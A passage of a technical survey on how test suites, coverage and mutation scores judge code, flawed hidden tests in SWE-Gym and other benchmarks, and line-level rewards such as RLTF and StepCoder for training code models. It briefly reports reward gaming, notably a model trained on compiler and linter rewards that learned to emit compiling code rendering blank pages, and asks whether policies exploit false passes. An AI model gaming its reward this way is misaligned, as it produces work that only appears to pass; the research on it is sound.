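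Both groups found that wrong values can disappear after the faulty function has returned. When Jahangirova and colleagues ran the whole Closure compiler on JavaScript files, 11.4% of the runs that reached a fault produced a wrong state but correct final output. Abou Assi and colleagues examined 464 strong cases in nine faulty versions of two other programs, placing one checker after the fault and another just before the function returned. In every case the state was still wrong when the function returned, and later code kept the error from affecting the output.

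Weak cases are therefore probably more common than strong ones in a short function whose whole return value is checked. Strong cases still occur within single methods, as in `f`. When Jahangirova and colleagues replaced the real faults with mutants, a wrong state did not become visible outside the method in 3.7% of runs.

### Coverage and the number of faults a suite detects

If running a faulty line often has no visible effect, a suite with high coverage may still detect few faults. Testing this requires many known faults, which are easy to produce as mutants. A suite kills a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. Line coverage measures only reach, but killing a mutant also requires infection, propagation and a test that checks the result.

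Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests of five large Java programs. They made 1,000 suites of each size, starting with 3, 10 and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 where the program had enough. Across suites of all sizes, coverage and mutation score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 means the suites rank in the same order on both. But larger suites score higher on both, and among suites of the same size the correlation was lower, typically low to moderate, and almost zero for one program, Joda Time. Stricter kinds of coverage, such as requiring every branch to run, made little difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor quality target for test suites.

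They also used a second score, which divided the kills by the number of mutants on lines that the suite ran. This score correlated less strongly with coverage. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a reply by a researcher in mutation analysis, points out a flaw in this score. If every test kills every mutant it reaches, the score is 1 for every suite, so it cannot correlate with coverage, even though coverage then determines exactly how many mutants a suite kills.

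The reply also objects to holding test suite size fixed, because developers do not set out to write a certain number of tests. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes co-wrote, develops this objection. Size and coverage rise together, so holding one fixed removes much of the variation in the other and weakens its correlation with fault detection.

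Chen and colleagues found a further problem in experiments that test whether a suite detects one particular real fault. Of the 6,068 tests available for one Closure fault, 23 detect it. A suite made of a random tenth of the 6,068 detects the fault 91% of the time. Because so few suites miss it, even a perfect relation between mutation score and detection could not produce a correlation above 0.56 under their assumptions. The observed correlation was 0.31, which looks weak only if the maximum is assumed to be 1. This objection does not apply directly to the 2014 experiment, which measured detection as a share of many mutants.

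Chen and colleagues instead built test suites for 231 real faults, one test at a time. In some suites each added test had to cover new code, in others it had to kill a new mutant, and in the rest it was chosen at random. Among suites of equal size, those chosen by coverage detected more faults than those chosen at random, and at least as many as those chosen by mutants until no code was left to cover. After that, only unkilled mutants gave a reason to add tests. At every size, the best approach was to choose tests by coverage first and then switch to mutants.

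Coverage also does well in comparisons between projects. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared suites from many open-source projects and found that statement coverage predicted mutation score better than branch or path coverage did. This is compatible with Inozemtseva and Holmes's results, since coverage can distinguish a well-tested project from a poorly tested one even if it cannot distinguish two similar suites for the same program.

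The same pattern appears in tests written by language models. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known faults. When the models were given the correct version of each method, the models whose tests covered more branches also detected more of the real faults, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. Among suites from a single model, the correlations were typically below 0.2.

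When the models saw the faulty version, coverage was only weakly related to fault detection, both within and across models. Here too, models copied faults into their tests. Given a method that wrongly treated two objects containing the text "abc" as unequal, one model wrote a test requiring them to be unequal. The same can happen when someone asks a model to test newly generated code, since that code may be wrong. One solution is to write the tests from the task description or take the expected outputs from a reference program.

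### Limits of the mutation score

One problem with mutation score is that some mutants cannot be killed by any test. Changing the corrected first line of `f` from `x = 2 + x` to `x = 6 + x` always alters the state after that line but never alters the remainder on division by 4. Testers call this an equivalent mutant because it produces the same output as the original for every input. No program can identify all equivalent mutants, and checking them by hand is slow. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite failed to kill was equivalent. This removed between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants, depending on the program, and some of those were probably real faults that the developers' tests missed.

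Other mutants are duplicates of one another, or so easy to kill that any test that kills a harder mutant also kills them. According to the 2015 reply, a suite that kills many easy mutants can therefore score higher than one aimed at a few difficult ones. The score also takes a lot of computing time. One of the five programs in the 2014 experiment had 50,302 mutants, and each could require another run of the suite.

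Mutation score is nevertheless related to the detection of real faults. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment on 357 real faults, in which mutation score correlated with fault detection more strongly than statement coverage did, even when coverage was held fixed. However, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen point out that the score cannot be used in the usual way on a faulty program. Mutation testing requires a suite that passes on the original program, so one would first have to discard the tests that expose the fault.

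### Finding and relabelling misleading tests

For fault localisation, a more direct remedy is to find the passing tests that ran the faulty line and either drop them or count them as failures. But the faulty line isn't known yet, so *FPA-Debug* (Feyzi, Nikravan and Parsa, 2016) groups tests with similar runs and relabels as failing any passing test that ends up in a group with failing ones. If a program has a single fault, every failing test must have run it, so a passing test with a similar run probably ran it too.

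Feyzi and Parsa (2018), in *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness*, use a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. It compares two runs by the order in which they went through the program's conditions and function calls. The method then relabels passing tests that the classifier places on the failing side.

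Feyzi and Parsa's example is a small calculator that returns a sum, a quotient or a maximum, and the branch that sets the maximum is faulty. Six of its twelve tests fail. Three others run the faulty branch but pass because the calculator returns the sum or the quotient instead of the maximum. The scores below are recomputed using the totals of failing and passing tests after relabelling. Feyzi and Parsa used the totals from before relabelling, which gave some Ochiai scores above 1.

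| Branch | Tarantula before | Tarantula after | Ochiai before | Ochiai after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the quotient (correct) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Sets the maximum (faulty) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Returns the sum (correct) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Returns the quotient (correct) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.47 |

Under Ochiai, the faulty branch ranked below the quotient calculation before relabelling and ranks first after it. Under Tarantula, it now ties with two correct branches that previously scored 0. Only the relabelled tests run those two branches, so every test that runs them now counts as a failure.

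This example assumes that the classifier picks exactly the right three tests. Feyzi and Parsa also report that their method improved rankings on a set of C programs. Relabelling works best with several failing tests to compare against. When there is only one, as for most of the Python bugs in the previous section, a passing test may resemble it for reasons unrelated to the fault. If that passing test never ran the faulty line, counting it as a failure raises the scores of correct lines and lowers the faulty line's score.

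### What full coverage implies about a line

If a suite covers every line, all its tests pass and the expected outputs are right, each line has run at least once without causing an error the tests could detect. A line may still have computed a wrong value on those inputs. Without full coverage, the tests give no direct evidence about the lines they never ran.

To estimate how much a passing test should reduce suspicion of a line it runs, suppose the line has a 10% chance of being faulty and every other line is correct. The test is certain to pass if the line is correct and passes with some probability q if it is faulty, so a pass multiplies the odds of a fault by q. In Defects4J, excluding Closure, about 94% of the developers' tests that ran a fault passed. At that rate, one pass would lower the probability of a fault only from 10% to 9.5%. In the runs that Jahangirova and colleagues generated,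 where they compared everything visible outside the method, 46% showed no difference. At that rate, one pass would lower the probability from 10% to 4.9%.

More passing tests lower the estimate further only if they could have failed for different reasons. Testing `f` on twenty inputs that are all odd lowers it no more than testing on one, because the fault doesn't affect the output for any odd input.

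A passing test that kills mutants of a line is stronger evidence that the line is correct than a test that only runs it, but only for the kinds of faults the mutants represent. With line 1 of `f` corrected, the input 5 kills the mutant `x = 3 + x`, which returns 0 instead of 3, but it does not kill the original fault, `x = 3 * x`.

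## How often training tests accept wrong programs or reject right ones

The estimates at the end of the previous section assumed that every expected output was right, which is not true of many tests in the collections used to train code-writing models. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 repair tasks from open-source projects. Each task consists of a project's code and an issue, which is a written bug report or change request. The model writes a patch (a set of edits to the code), and hidden tests determine whether the patch earns a reward of 1 or 0.

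The hidden tests come from the developers who resolved the issue. SWE-Gym admits a task if the developers' repair passes the tests and the unrepaired code fails them. This check ensures that at least one patch can receive the reward, but other correct patches may still fail the tests and wrong ones may pass.

### How the audit reached its verdicts

Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, review each check in the tests that a repair must turn from failing to passing. If either model flagged a check as possibly rejecting a correct patch, agents built on both models each tried to prove it by writing a patch that followed the issue but differed from the developers' repair in the suspect detail, then running the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a patch and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue.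 The models reviewed each other's patches and debated in 374 tasks, mostly because their verdicts conflicted or were uncertain, and this cleared 171 of them.

Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) had a test that could reject a correct patch. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one model upheld the other 128. Two of the paper's authors then labelled a sample without seeing the verdicts. They agreed that 33 of 45 suspect checks depended on something that neither the issue nor the code settles. Among 30 checks from tasks that had passed the audit, one annotator found three with this problem and the other found one. The 55% may therefore be somewhat too high, but tests that could reject a correct patch would still be common.

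The repaired tasks provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. In one task, the issue describes a bug where removing a nonexistent permission raises no error. The hidden test also required the error message to read "No policy is associated with the given resource", which isn't in the issue. Qwen3.5-9B, the small model used for training, solved this task in none of eight attempts. After the auditors added a sentence giving the message, it solved the task in seven of eight. Across 154 repaired tasks, the average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1, while on 92 unchanged tasks it stayed the same.

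### What causes each kind of error

False failures in SWE-Gym arise because developers wrote the tests for their own fix, while the model is given only the issue. About half of the flawed tasks test behaviour not requested in the issue. In one task, the issue was a request for one function to return its results in pages, but the hidden test also requires this of a second function. Other tests require a particular interface, an exact string or an arbitrary design choice, each in about a fifth of the flawed tasks (a task can have several causes). Such tests may still be useful to the original project because they protect the behaviour its developers chose.

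A wrong program can pass when the tests don't check the behaviour it gets wrong. The tests may never run the faulty line, or every test that runs it may pass anyway, which is called coincidental correctness. In one SWE-Gym task, a patch to the data library pandas passed every test even though it ignored one of the function's arguments.

To measure false passes, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches by Qwen3.5-9B that passed the tests of audited tasks. They counted a patch as a false pass only if both auditing models called it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked in the original code and still worked after the developers' repair. By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because the auditors could not settle another 37.3% and the rule misses patches that only leave the job unfinished. However, one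 human annotator agreed with the verdict in only 10 of 15 sampled cases, and the other in 12.

### Unsolved tasks and the training signal

Tasks that the model never solves are the most likely to have tests that reject correct patches. In a training set of 512 original SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those that Qwen3.5-9B never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human annotators' labels from an earlier project show a similar gap, 61% compared with 21%. Incorrect patches that pass the tests are spread more evenly, making up 19% to 36% of passing patches across difficulty levels.

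Model developers often drop tasks that were never solved, assuming they are too hard. This filter removes 40% of the flawed tasks in the set but has little effect on what the policy learns, because GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails. The never-solved flawed tasks supplied only 0.9% of the groups with any training signal. The filter keeps all the flawed tasks that were sometimes solved, which supplied 19.5%.

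In another pandas task, the patch must add a warning when someone uses an outdated form of input. The hidden test requires the developers' exact wording, which can't be worked out from the issue. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. Two used the developers' wording and passed, while four others failed only the test of the wording. The group's average reward was 0.25, so the two that passed got an advantage of 0.75, and those four got −0.25 on every token.

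Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of 512 tasks, three times each, and measured the share of tasks it solved in two benchmarks of software repair:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced by sometimes-solved ones | 61.3% | 51.4% |
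| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with tests added against false passes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The audited tasks were matched to the original ones in difficulty. Results from the two groups of runs overlap on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across both benchmarks than any run on original tasks. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the advantage came mainly from replacing flawed tasks. The replacements may have helped by reducing misleading rewards or by supplying hard tasks that the model could solve, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

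Adding tests against false passes made no detectable difference. The auditors turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests for 143 tasks, and these caught about a quarter of the false passes in a later sample. Training with the new tests hardly taught the policy to avoid the mistakes they catch, since its rewards on those tasks fell by 13 points, about as much as for a policy that had never trained with them. Even a drop in false passes might not have changed the scores, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches.

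### Longer test suites and what they exposed

Researchers have known for years that short test suites accept wrong programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system for solving programming-contest problems that came with about 12 tests each. The researchers examined one passing solution from one of their models for each of 50 problems and found that 62% of the solutions were wrong. They then made new test inputs by altering existing ones, for instance by adding one to a number or swapping characters. They kept an input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it.

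With an average of 204 tests per problem, the share of false passes fell to 4% (two of 50 solutions). The extra tests don't explain the whole drop, because the team also discarded problems whose tests were still too weak. Even then, 46% of the accepted solutions were either wrong or too slow for the contest's limits. The initial 62% was high partly because the model could make up to a million attempts per problem, which gave it many chances to produce a wrong program that passed.

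In 2023, the EvalPlus project did something similar for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, and for MBPP, a collection of basic ones. MBPP originally had three tests per task, and EvalPlus generated about 105. EvalPlus counts a program as correct only if it passes both the old and the new tests, so a model's score can only stay the same or fall. On HumanEval it fell, because the new tests rejected solutions that the old ones had accepted.

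Some reference solutions were also wrong. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) ran the reference programs of HumanEval and a selection from MBPP against the strongest available tests, and 17 of 164 HumanEval programs and 8 of 91 MBPP programs failed. Farrag compared disputed programs with the written tasks and found that some of the longer test suites were wrong and some tasks were ambiguous about the right answer. Later counterexamples exposed faults in 79 programs that had passed this audit, many of them Java translations that failed on, for example, very large integers. Farrag also found that the MBPP tests in an earlier study's released data defined their checks but never called them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 labelled as buggy.

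Larger benchmarks have the same problems. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that stronger tests reject a fifth of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. They also cite an OpenAI audit that judged about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro to be broken.

### When a policy trains on wrong verdicts

The effect on training depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on another property, such as the answer's format. A policy can learn to exploit or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones. Errors in test suites are systematic because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time.

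In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) added systematic errors to the rewards for arithmetic tasks. False failures acted much like random noise, which mostly slows learning. False passes could stop progress early or make performance collapse.

In Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the false passes that occur naturally in a code benchmark did much less damage. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on 250 MBPP tasks, with rewards from either the original tests or the EvalPlus tests. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the model trained with the EvalPlus tests scored only 0.2 points higher on held-out tasks, and the data rule out a gap much above 0.75 points. False passes did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the model had apparently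 not learned to seek them out. An audit confirmed as wrong only 48% of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the EvalPlus ones, so failing a longer suite does not prove that a program is faulty.

The results from SWE-Gym and the arithmetic experiment seem to conflict on which kind of error matters more. One likely reason is that false failures in SWE-Gym not only withhold rewards from some correct patches but also favor those that happen to match an unstated detail. Another is that the false passes in MBPP and SWE-Gym were ordinary mistakes of many kinds, which give a policy less to exploit than a single error built into the reward. Larger models trained for longer might still find something to exploit.

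### The limits of generating more tests

Generated tests miss many faults even when their expected outputs are right. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), Le, Bao and colleagues asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from automatic repair tools, with five developers for each patch. By majority vote, the developers judged 152 of the patches incorrect. Le and colleagues then ran two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, using the human repair as the reference solution. DiffTGen was designed to look for inputs on which the patch and the human repair differ, but it exposed 27 of the incorrect patches (18%). Randoop exposed 31 (20%), and together they exposed 51, about a third.

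Without a reference solution, the expected outputs become a problem too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 language models write tests for tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and a third collection, APPS. The prompt contained the task description along with either a correct or an incorrect program:

| | With correct code | With incorrect code |
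|---|---|---|
| Tests with the right expected output | 73.9% | 47.1% |
| Line coverage of the correct program | 96.8% | 86.5% |
| Faulty programs detected | 47.4% | 38.1% |

When the models were given only the description, about 72% of their tests were right, so if the only available code is unverified, models write more accurate tests without it. Even the tests written from correct code detected fewer than half of the faulty programs, although they covered nearly every line. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but the 2026 studies described earlier also found that models tend to copy faults from the code into the tests.

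Wrong tests are especially harmful when a program must pass every test to earn a reward. Adding a test can then turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse, so it can remove false passes but can also create false failures. If each of ten tests independently has a 90% chance of being right, and a correct program fails every wrong test, the program passes all ten about 35% of the time.

Counting the tests that each program passes is more forgiving. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this count will rank a correct program above a wrong one, given enough independent tests. The condition is that μ is positive, where

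μ = p × (1 − a) − (1 − p) × b

Here p is the probability that a generated test is right, a is the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and b is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. The first term is the correct program's gain from right tests that the wrong program fails, and the second is the correct program's loss from wrong tests that the wrong program passes.

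In one of their experiments, a was 36.5% and b was 9.1%. At those rates, μ is positive if more than about 13% of the tests are right, because most wrong tests fail both programs and so don't affect the ranking. If the tests copy the program's fault, b is much higher. With b at 90%, more than 59% of the tests would have to be right for μ to be positive, and fewer than that were right among the tests that Huang and colleagues' models wrote from incorrect code.

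Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* that using more tests helps. When they chose among 200 candidate programs by counting the tests each passed, going from one model-written test to 100 improved the choice, most of all on hard problems. Wang and colleagues used model-written tests as training rewards. A 14-billion-parameter model improved about as much with tests from their specially trained 4-billion-parameter test writer as with the benchmark's own tests. Model-written tests can therefore replace human-written ones during training, but the test writer had learned from tasks with trusted tests.

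Tests that detect more faults may not help a model write better programs. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) built two suites of three tests for each of 180 tasks. One suite detected 92.3% of a set of faulty programs, nearly all of them mutants, and the other detected 62.0%. Five models then wrote programs with one suite or the other in the prompt. Their success rates with the two suites differed by between −0.6 and +1.1 points, within the margin of error. The tests served as examples rather than rewards, so the study leaves open whether stronger suites make better rewards.

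### From wrong verdicts to wrong line labels

A false pass makes every line of a wrong program look right. A false failure makes a correct program look wrong, so any method that has to name a faulty line will blame a correct one. To see how much this matters, suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs of ten lines each. Of these, 400 are correct and 600 have exactly one faulty line. The tests pass 20% of the wrong programs and fail 10% of the correct ones:

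| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 400 correct programs | 360 | 40 |
| 600 wrong programs | 120 | 480 |

A quarter of the 480 passing programs are wrong, close to the share in SWE-Gym. Labelling every line of the passing programs as right gives the correct label to 4,680 of 4,800 lines (97.5%), but the other 120 are a fifth of all the faulty lines the policy wrote.

In each of the 520 failing programs, suppose a method names one line as faulty:

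| | Method always finds the faulty line if there is one | Method finds it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty lines blamed | 480 | 240 |
| Correct lines blamed | 40 | 280 |
| Share of blame that is deserved | 92% | 46% |
| Faulty lines labelled as right | 120 | 360 |

Of the 360 faults missed with the weaker method, 240 are missed because of the method and 120 because the faulty programs pass the tests. A better method would still miss those 120, because it examines only programs that fail.

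When the policy is weak, a larger share of the programs that pass the same tests are wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 programs are correct, 45 correct and 190 wrong programs pass, so 81% of the passing programs are wrong. A share of false passes measured with one model therefore cannot be applied to another.

The example spreads false failures evenly over the correct programs, but in SWE-Gym they are concentrated in particular tasks, so the same kind of correct line is repeatedly blamed and the errors do not average out. In the pandas task with the exact warning text, a method that compared a rejected patch with the developers' repair could correctly trace the failure to the line containing the warning, even though that line does what the issue asks. An outcome reward spreads the undeserved penalty over the whole patch, but a line label would concentrate it on that line.

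## Penalising the line in an error message and ignoring lines no test ran

When a program crashes, Python reports the line where it stopped, and a coverage tool can record which lines ran before that. Two early methods used this information to direct a training signal at parts of a program. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) penalised the line in the error message, and *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) updated the model only on code that the tests ran. The models they trained were weak by today's standards, so their scores are only of historical interest, but systems from 2026 still use versions of both ideas.

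### How RLTF turns an error message into a penalty

Liu and colleagues trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, on APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python problems with about 21 tests each. They combined three rewards. The coarse reward applies to every token of the program:

- 1 if the program passes every test
- −0.3 if it runs but fails a test
- −0.6 if it crashes
- −1 if it has a syntax error

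The adaptive reward also applies to every token, but it rises with the share of tests passed:

adaptive reward = −0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / all tests)

A program that passes 15 of 20 tests gets 0.675. RLTF subtracts the reward of the model's best earlier program for the same task from both of these rewards, so a new program must score higher than that one to get a positive result.

The fine-grained reward is for programs with errors. It is −0.3, and the type of error determines where it goes:

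| Where the penalty goes | Type of error |
|---|---|
| The reported line | Most syntax errors, index out of range, wrong type, invalid value, missing dictionary key, undefined name, division by zero, failed import, no input left to read, and most other errors |
| The whole program | Timeout, too many nested recursive calls, syntax error because the program hit the length limit |
| Nowhere | Unclosed triple quotes, wrong indentation |

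The reasoning is that changing the reported line would stop an index error, while runaway recursion usually comes from the logic of the whole program. Liu and colleagues ignored indentation errors because they have too many possible causes.

The penalty reaches the tokens through this term of the training loss:

fine-grained loss = −α × R × Σ log p(wₜ)

R is −0.3, the sum runs over the penalised tokens wₜ, and p(wₜ) is the probability the model gave to each. Lowering the loss during training makes these tokens less likely. The weight α is the length of the program divided by the length of the penalised part, so a short line counts as much as a whole program would.

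Suppose a program has twelve lines of ten tokens each and crashes on line 7 with an index error. Then α is 12, and each token in line 7 gets −0.3 × 12, or −3.6. If the model's best earlier program ran but failed a test, the coarse reward adds −0.6 − (−0.3), or −0.3, to every token. Without the adaptive reward, each token in line 7 gets a total of −3.9, and every other token gets −0.3.

To measure what each reward contributed, Liu and colleagues added them one at a time. The table shows the share of 5,000 test problems that the model solved in one attempt, or in at least one of 1,000 attempts:

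| Training | One attempt | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 1.30% | 17.80% |
| With the coarse reward | 1.37% | 18.31% |
| With the fine-grained reward as well | 1.41% | 19.32% |
| With all three rewards | 1.45% | 19.92% |

The fine-grained reward raised the one-attempt score by 0.04 percentage points, or two problems out of 5,000, and the 1,000-attempt score by about 50 problems. The size of the penalty made little difference. In a separate comparison, penalties from −0.1 to −0.5 all gave one-attempt scores between 1.36% and 1.40%, compared with 1.31% without a penalty.

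These experiments don't show that the location of the penalty caused the improvement. The fine-grained reward also increases the total penalty for crashes, and no run applied the same extra penalty to the whole program or to a random line. In a test with a larger model, RLTF reduced the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile, but some of the programs that no longer crashed gave wrong answers instead. Liu and colleagues concluded that their method was better at fixing crashes than logic errors.

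### When the reported line is not the faulty one

A line can crash because of a bad value from an earlier line. This function should return the name of the month, and `NAMES` is a list of the twelve names:

```python
def month_name(date):            # text such as "2026-12-05"
    parts = date.split("-")      # line 1
    month = int(parts[0])        # line 2, should be parts[1]
    return NAMES[month - 1]      # line 3
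```

Line 2 reads the year instead of the month, so line 3 tries to look up the 2,026th name and crashes. RLTF's fine-grained penalty applies only to line 3, even though that line is correct. The coarse penalty applies to line 2, but no more strongly than to the rest of the program.

The line named in an error message is often not the faulty one. *Casper* (2015) examined crashes in Java programs that tried to use a missing object, and in half of them the error message gave no information about the root cause. *SPoC* (2019), which generated programs from pseudocode, found that the compiler reported the wrong line 21.7% of the time, for example when the program used a variable that an earlier line should have declared. In the data for *MACER* (2020), a tool that repairs compilation errors, the compiler reported the right line in about 80% of the cases where only one line needed repair. In about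 90%, the line to repair was either the reported line or one directly above or below it.

The recursion rule can err in the other direction and penalise a whole program for one wrong character. *DebugBench* (2024) gives the example of a factorial function that calls itself with `n+1` instead of `n-1`. The function never reaches its stopping condition, and the resulting error message doesn't help locate the mistake. In Python this would be a recursion error, so RLTF would penalise every token.

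Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, spread the penalty over neighbouring lines. A line three lines away still gets a quarter of it:

share of the penalty = max(0, 1 − distance / 4)

In `month_name`, line 2 would get three quarters of the penalty on line 3. Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to write web interfaces, and penalised lines flagged by a compiler, a linter (a program that checks code for suspicious patterns without running it) and a language model that reads the code. With the same whole-program rewards, their method was up to 1.9 times as fast as GRPO at reaching a given rate of programs that compile and display. However, most settings had only one training run, and the method also changed how GRPO weights programs of different lengths. The compile rate is also the measure that compiler penalties are most likely to improve. When the compiler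 and linter supplied all the rewards, about 74% of the programs compiled, but the model had learned to write code that produced blank pages.

### Wrong answers without an error message

Many faults never cause a crash. This function should take 10% off an order of ten or more items:

```python
def price(n, unit):
    total = n * unit             # line 1
    if n > 10:                   # line 2, should be n >= 10
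        total = total * 0.9      # line 3
    return total                 # line 4
```

For ten items at 5 each, it returns 50 instead of 45. There is no error message, so RLTF has no line to penalise and can only use the two whole-program rewards. Tools for finding bugs from crash reports have the same limitation. The one in *FauxPy* (2024), for example, returns an empty list if no test crashes.

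Wrong answers are also the most common kind of failure in several recent tests. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) found that 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failed programs gave wrong answers, while 10 crashed and 6 didn't compile. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80 of 115 failures were wrong answers and only 3 were crashes. Another 31 didn't compile. Jha and Jha attribute this high number to a prompt that disrupted the formatting by asking for a long explanation first.

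The proportion of each kind of failure depends on the task. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on problems with known fast algorithms. Of the failed test cases, 46.6% were wrong answers, 30.2% were timeouts and 23.2% were crashes or other errors. Since RLTF penalises the whole program for a timeout, fewer than a quarter of these failures would give it a specific line to penalise. On related problems with no known fast algorithm, crashes and other errors were the largest group at 44.1%, but nearly half of them came from malformed or truncated code.

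### StepCoder's curriculum and mask

StepCoder combines a curriculum, which makes tasks easier at first, with a mask, which removes some tokens from the training update. It doesn't need an error message.

StepCoder uses a curriculum because a policy rarely earns a reward if a program has many places to go wrong. If a task needs three conditional statements and the policy gets each right half the time, it gets all three right only one time in eight. StepCoder gives the policy the first part of a reference solution and asks it to write the rest. If only the last conditional is missing, the policy succeeds about half the time. Once its success rate on a task passes a threshold, StepCoder moves the starting point back towards the beginning, until the policy has to write the whole program.

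The starting points are at conditional statements, and the number of stages is the square root of the number of conditionals, rounded up. For a solution with nine conditionals, the policy writes roughly the last third in the first stage, the last two thirds in the second, and everything in the third. The training update leaves out the part the policy was given from the reference solution. If that solution is correct, any fault in the finished program must be in the part the policy wrote.

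The mask gives each token a 1 if a test ran it and a 0 if not, and only tokens with a 1 count in the update. Dou and colleagues illustrate this with a solution from APPS where one test input runs only 75% of the code. The reward depends only on that part, so they argue that the other 25% should not be penalised or rewarded.

Dou and colleagues also found that APPS was not clean enough for this kind of training. Some problems had no inputs, outputs or reference solution, and some solutions did not run or did not produce the expected outputs. They removed incomplete problems, put the tests into a standard format, ran the solutions and checked each problem by hand. Where outputs disagreed, they corrected the expected output or dropped the problem. The resulting dataset, APPS+, has 7,456 problems with an average of three tests each.

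They then trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, in several ways and measured the share of APPS+ test problems it solved in one attempt:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning only | 29.8% |
| PPO | 31.7% |
| RLTF | 32.7% |
| PPO with the mask | 34.6% |
| PPO with the curriculum | 35.5% |
| PPO with both (StepCoder) | 36.1% |

The mask added 2.9 points on its own but only 0.6 when the model already had the curriculum, possibly because the curriculum leaves the given part out of the update and so already removes many tokens unrelated to the mistake. The advantage over simpler training may also depend on the setup, since both RLTF and StepCoder's mask scored slightly below plain GRPO in the 2026 comparison by Kumar and colleagues.

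### What the mask removes

With the test of ten items, `price` runs lines 1, 2 and 4. The mask removes the penalty from line 3, but lines 1 and 4, which are correct, are still penalised along with the faulty comparison in line 2. If a short program has no branches and runs to the end, the mask removes nothing. Kumar and colleagues point out that the mask cannot distinguish between tokens that have run, and about 35% of the programs in their training ran without crashing but failed because of a logic error. The mask removes more if a program crashes early in every test, because none of the later lines run. A program with a syntax error runs no lines at all, so by the same rule none of its tokens would get the penalty.

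The mask sometimes removes the penalty from a faulty line. Suppose line 3 of `price` is also wrong and multiplies by 0.09. It should have run in the test of ten items, but the faulty comparison skipped it, so it gets no penalty. Or suppose the policy writes the discount below the `return` statement, where it can never run. The mask exempts that line even though its position is the mistake.

The mask is more helpful when a wrong program passes its tests. The leap-year function from the first section passes the tests for 2024 and 2000 because neither test runs the faulty line 4, so the mask withholds the reward from that line. It can't do this in cases of coincidental correctness, where the faulty line runs but the test still passes.

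In contrast, the system in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write interactive web pages, penalises code that never ran. An agent clicks through each page, and the system records which functions ran during each successful action. If the page scores below its group's average, code that directly carried out a successful action gets half the penalty weight of code that no successful action ran, so code that never ran keeps its full weight. Wang and colleagues chose to trace successes because the code responsible for a failed action may be missing or may never have run. With this change, the functionality score for small games rose from 58.2 to 63.2. Accuracy on ordinary web pages ended up about the same (56.9%, against 56.8% without the change), but training reached that level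 in about 30 steps instead of 70.

### What adding tests changes

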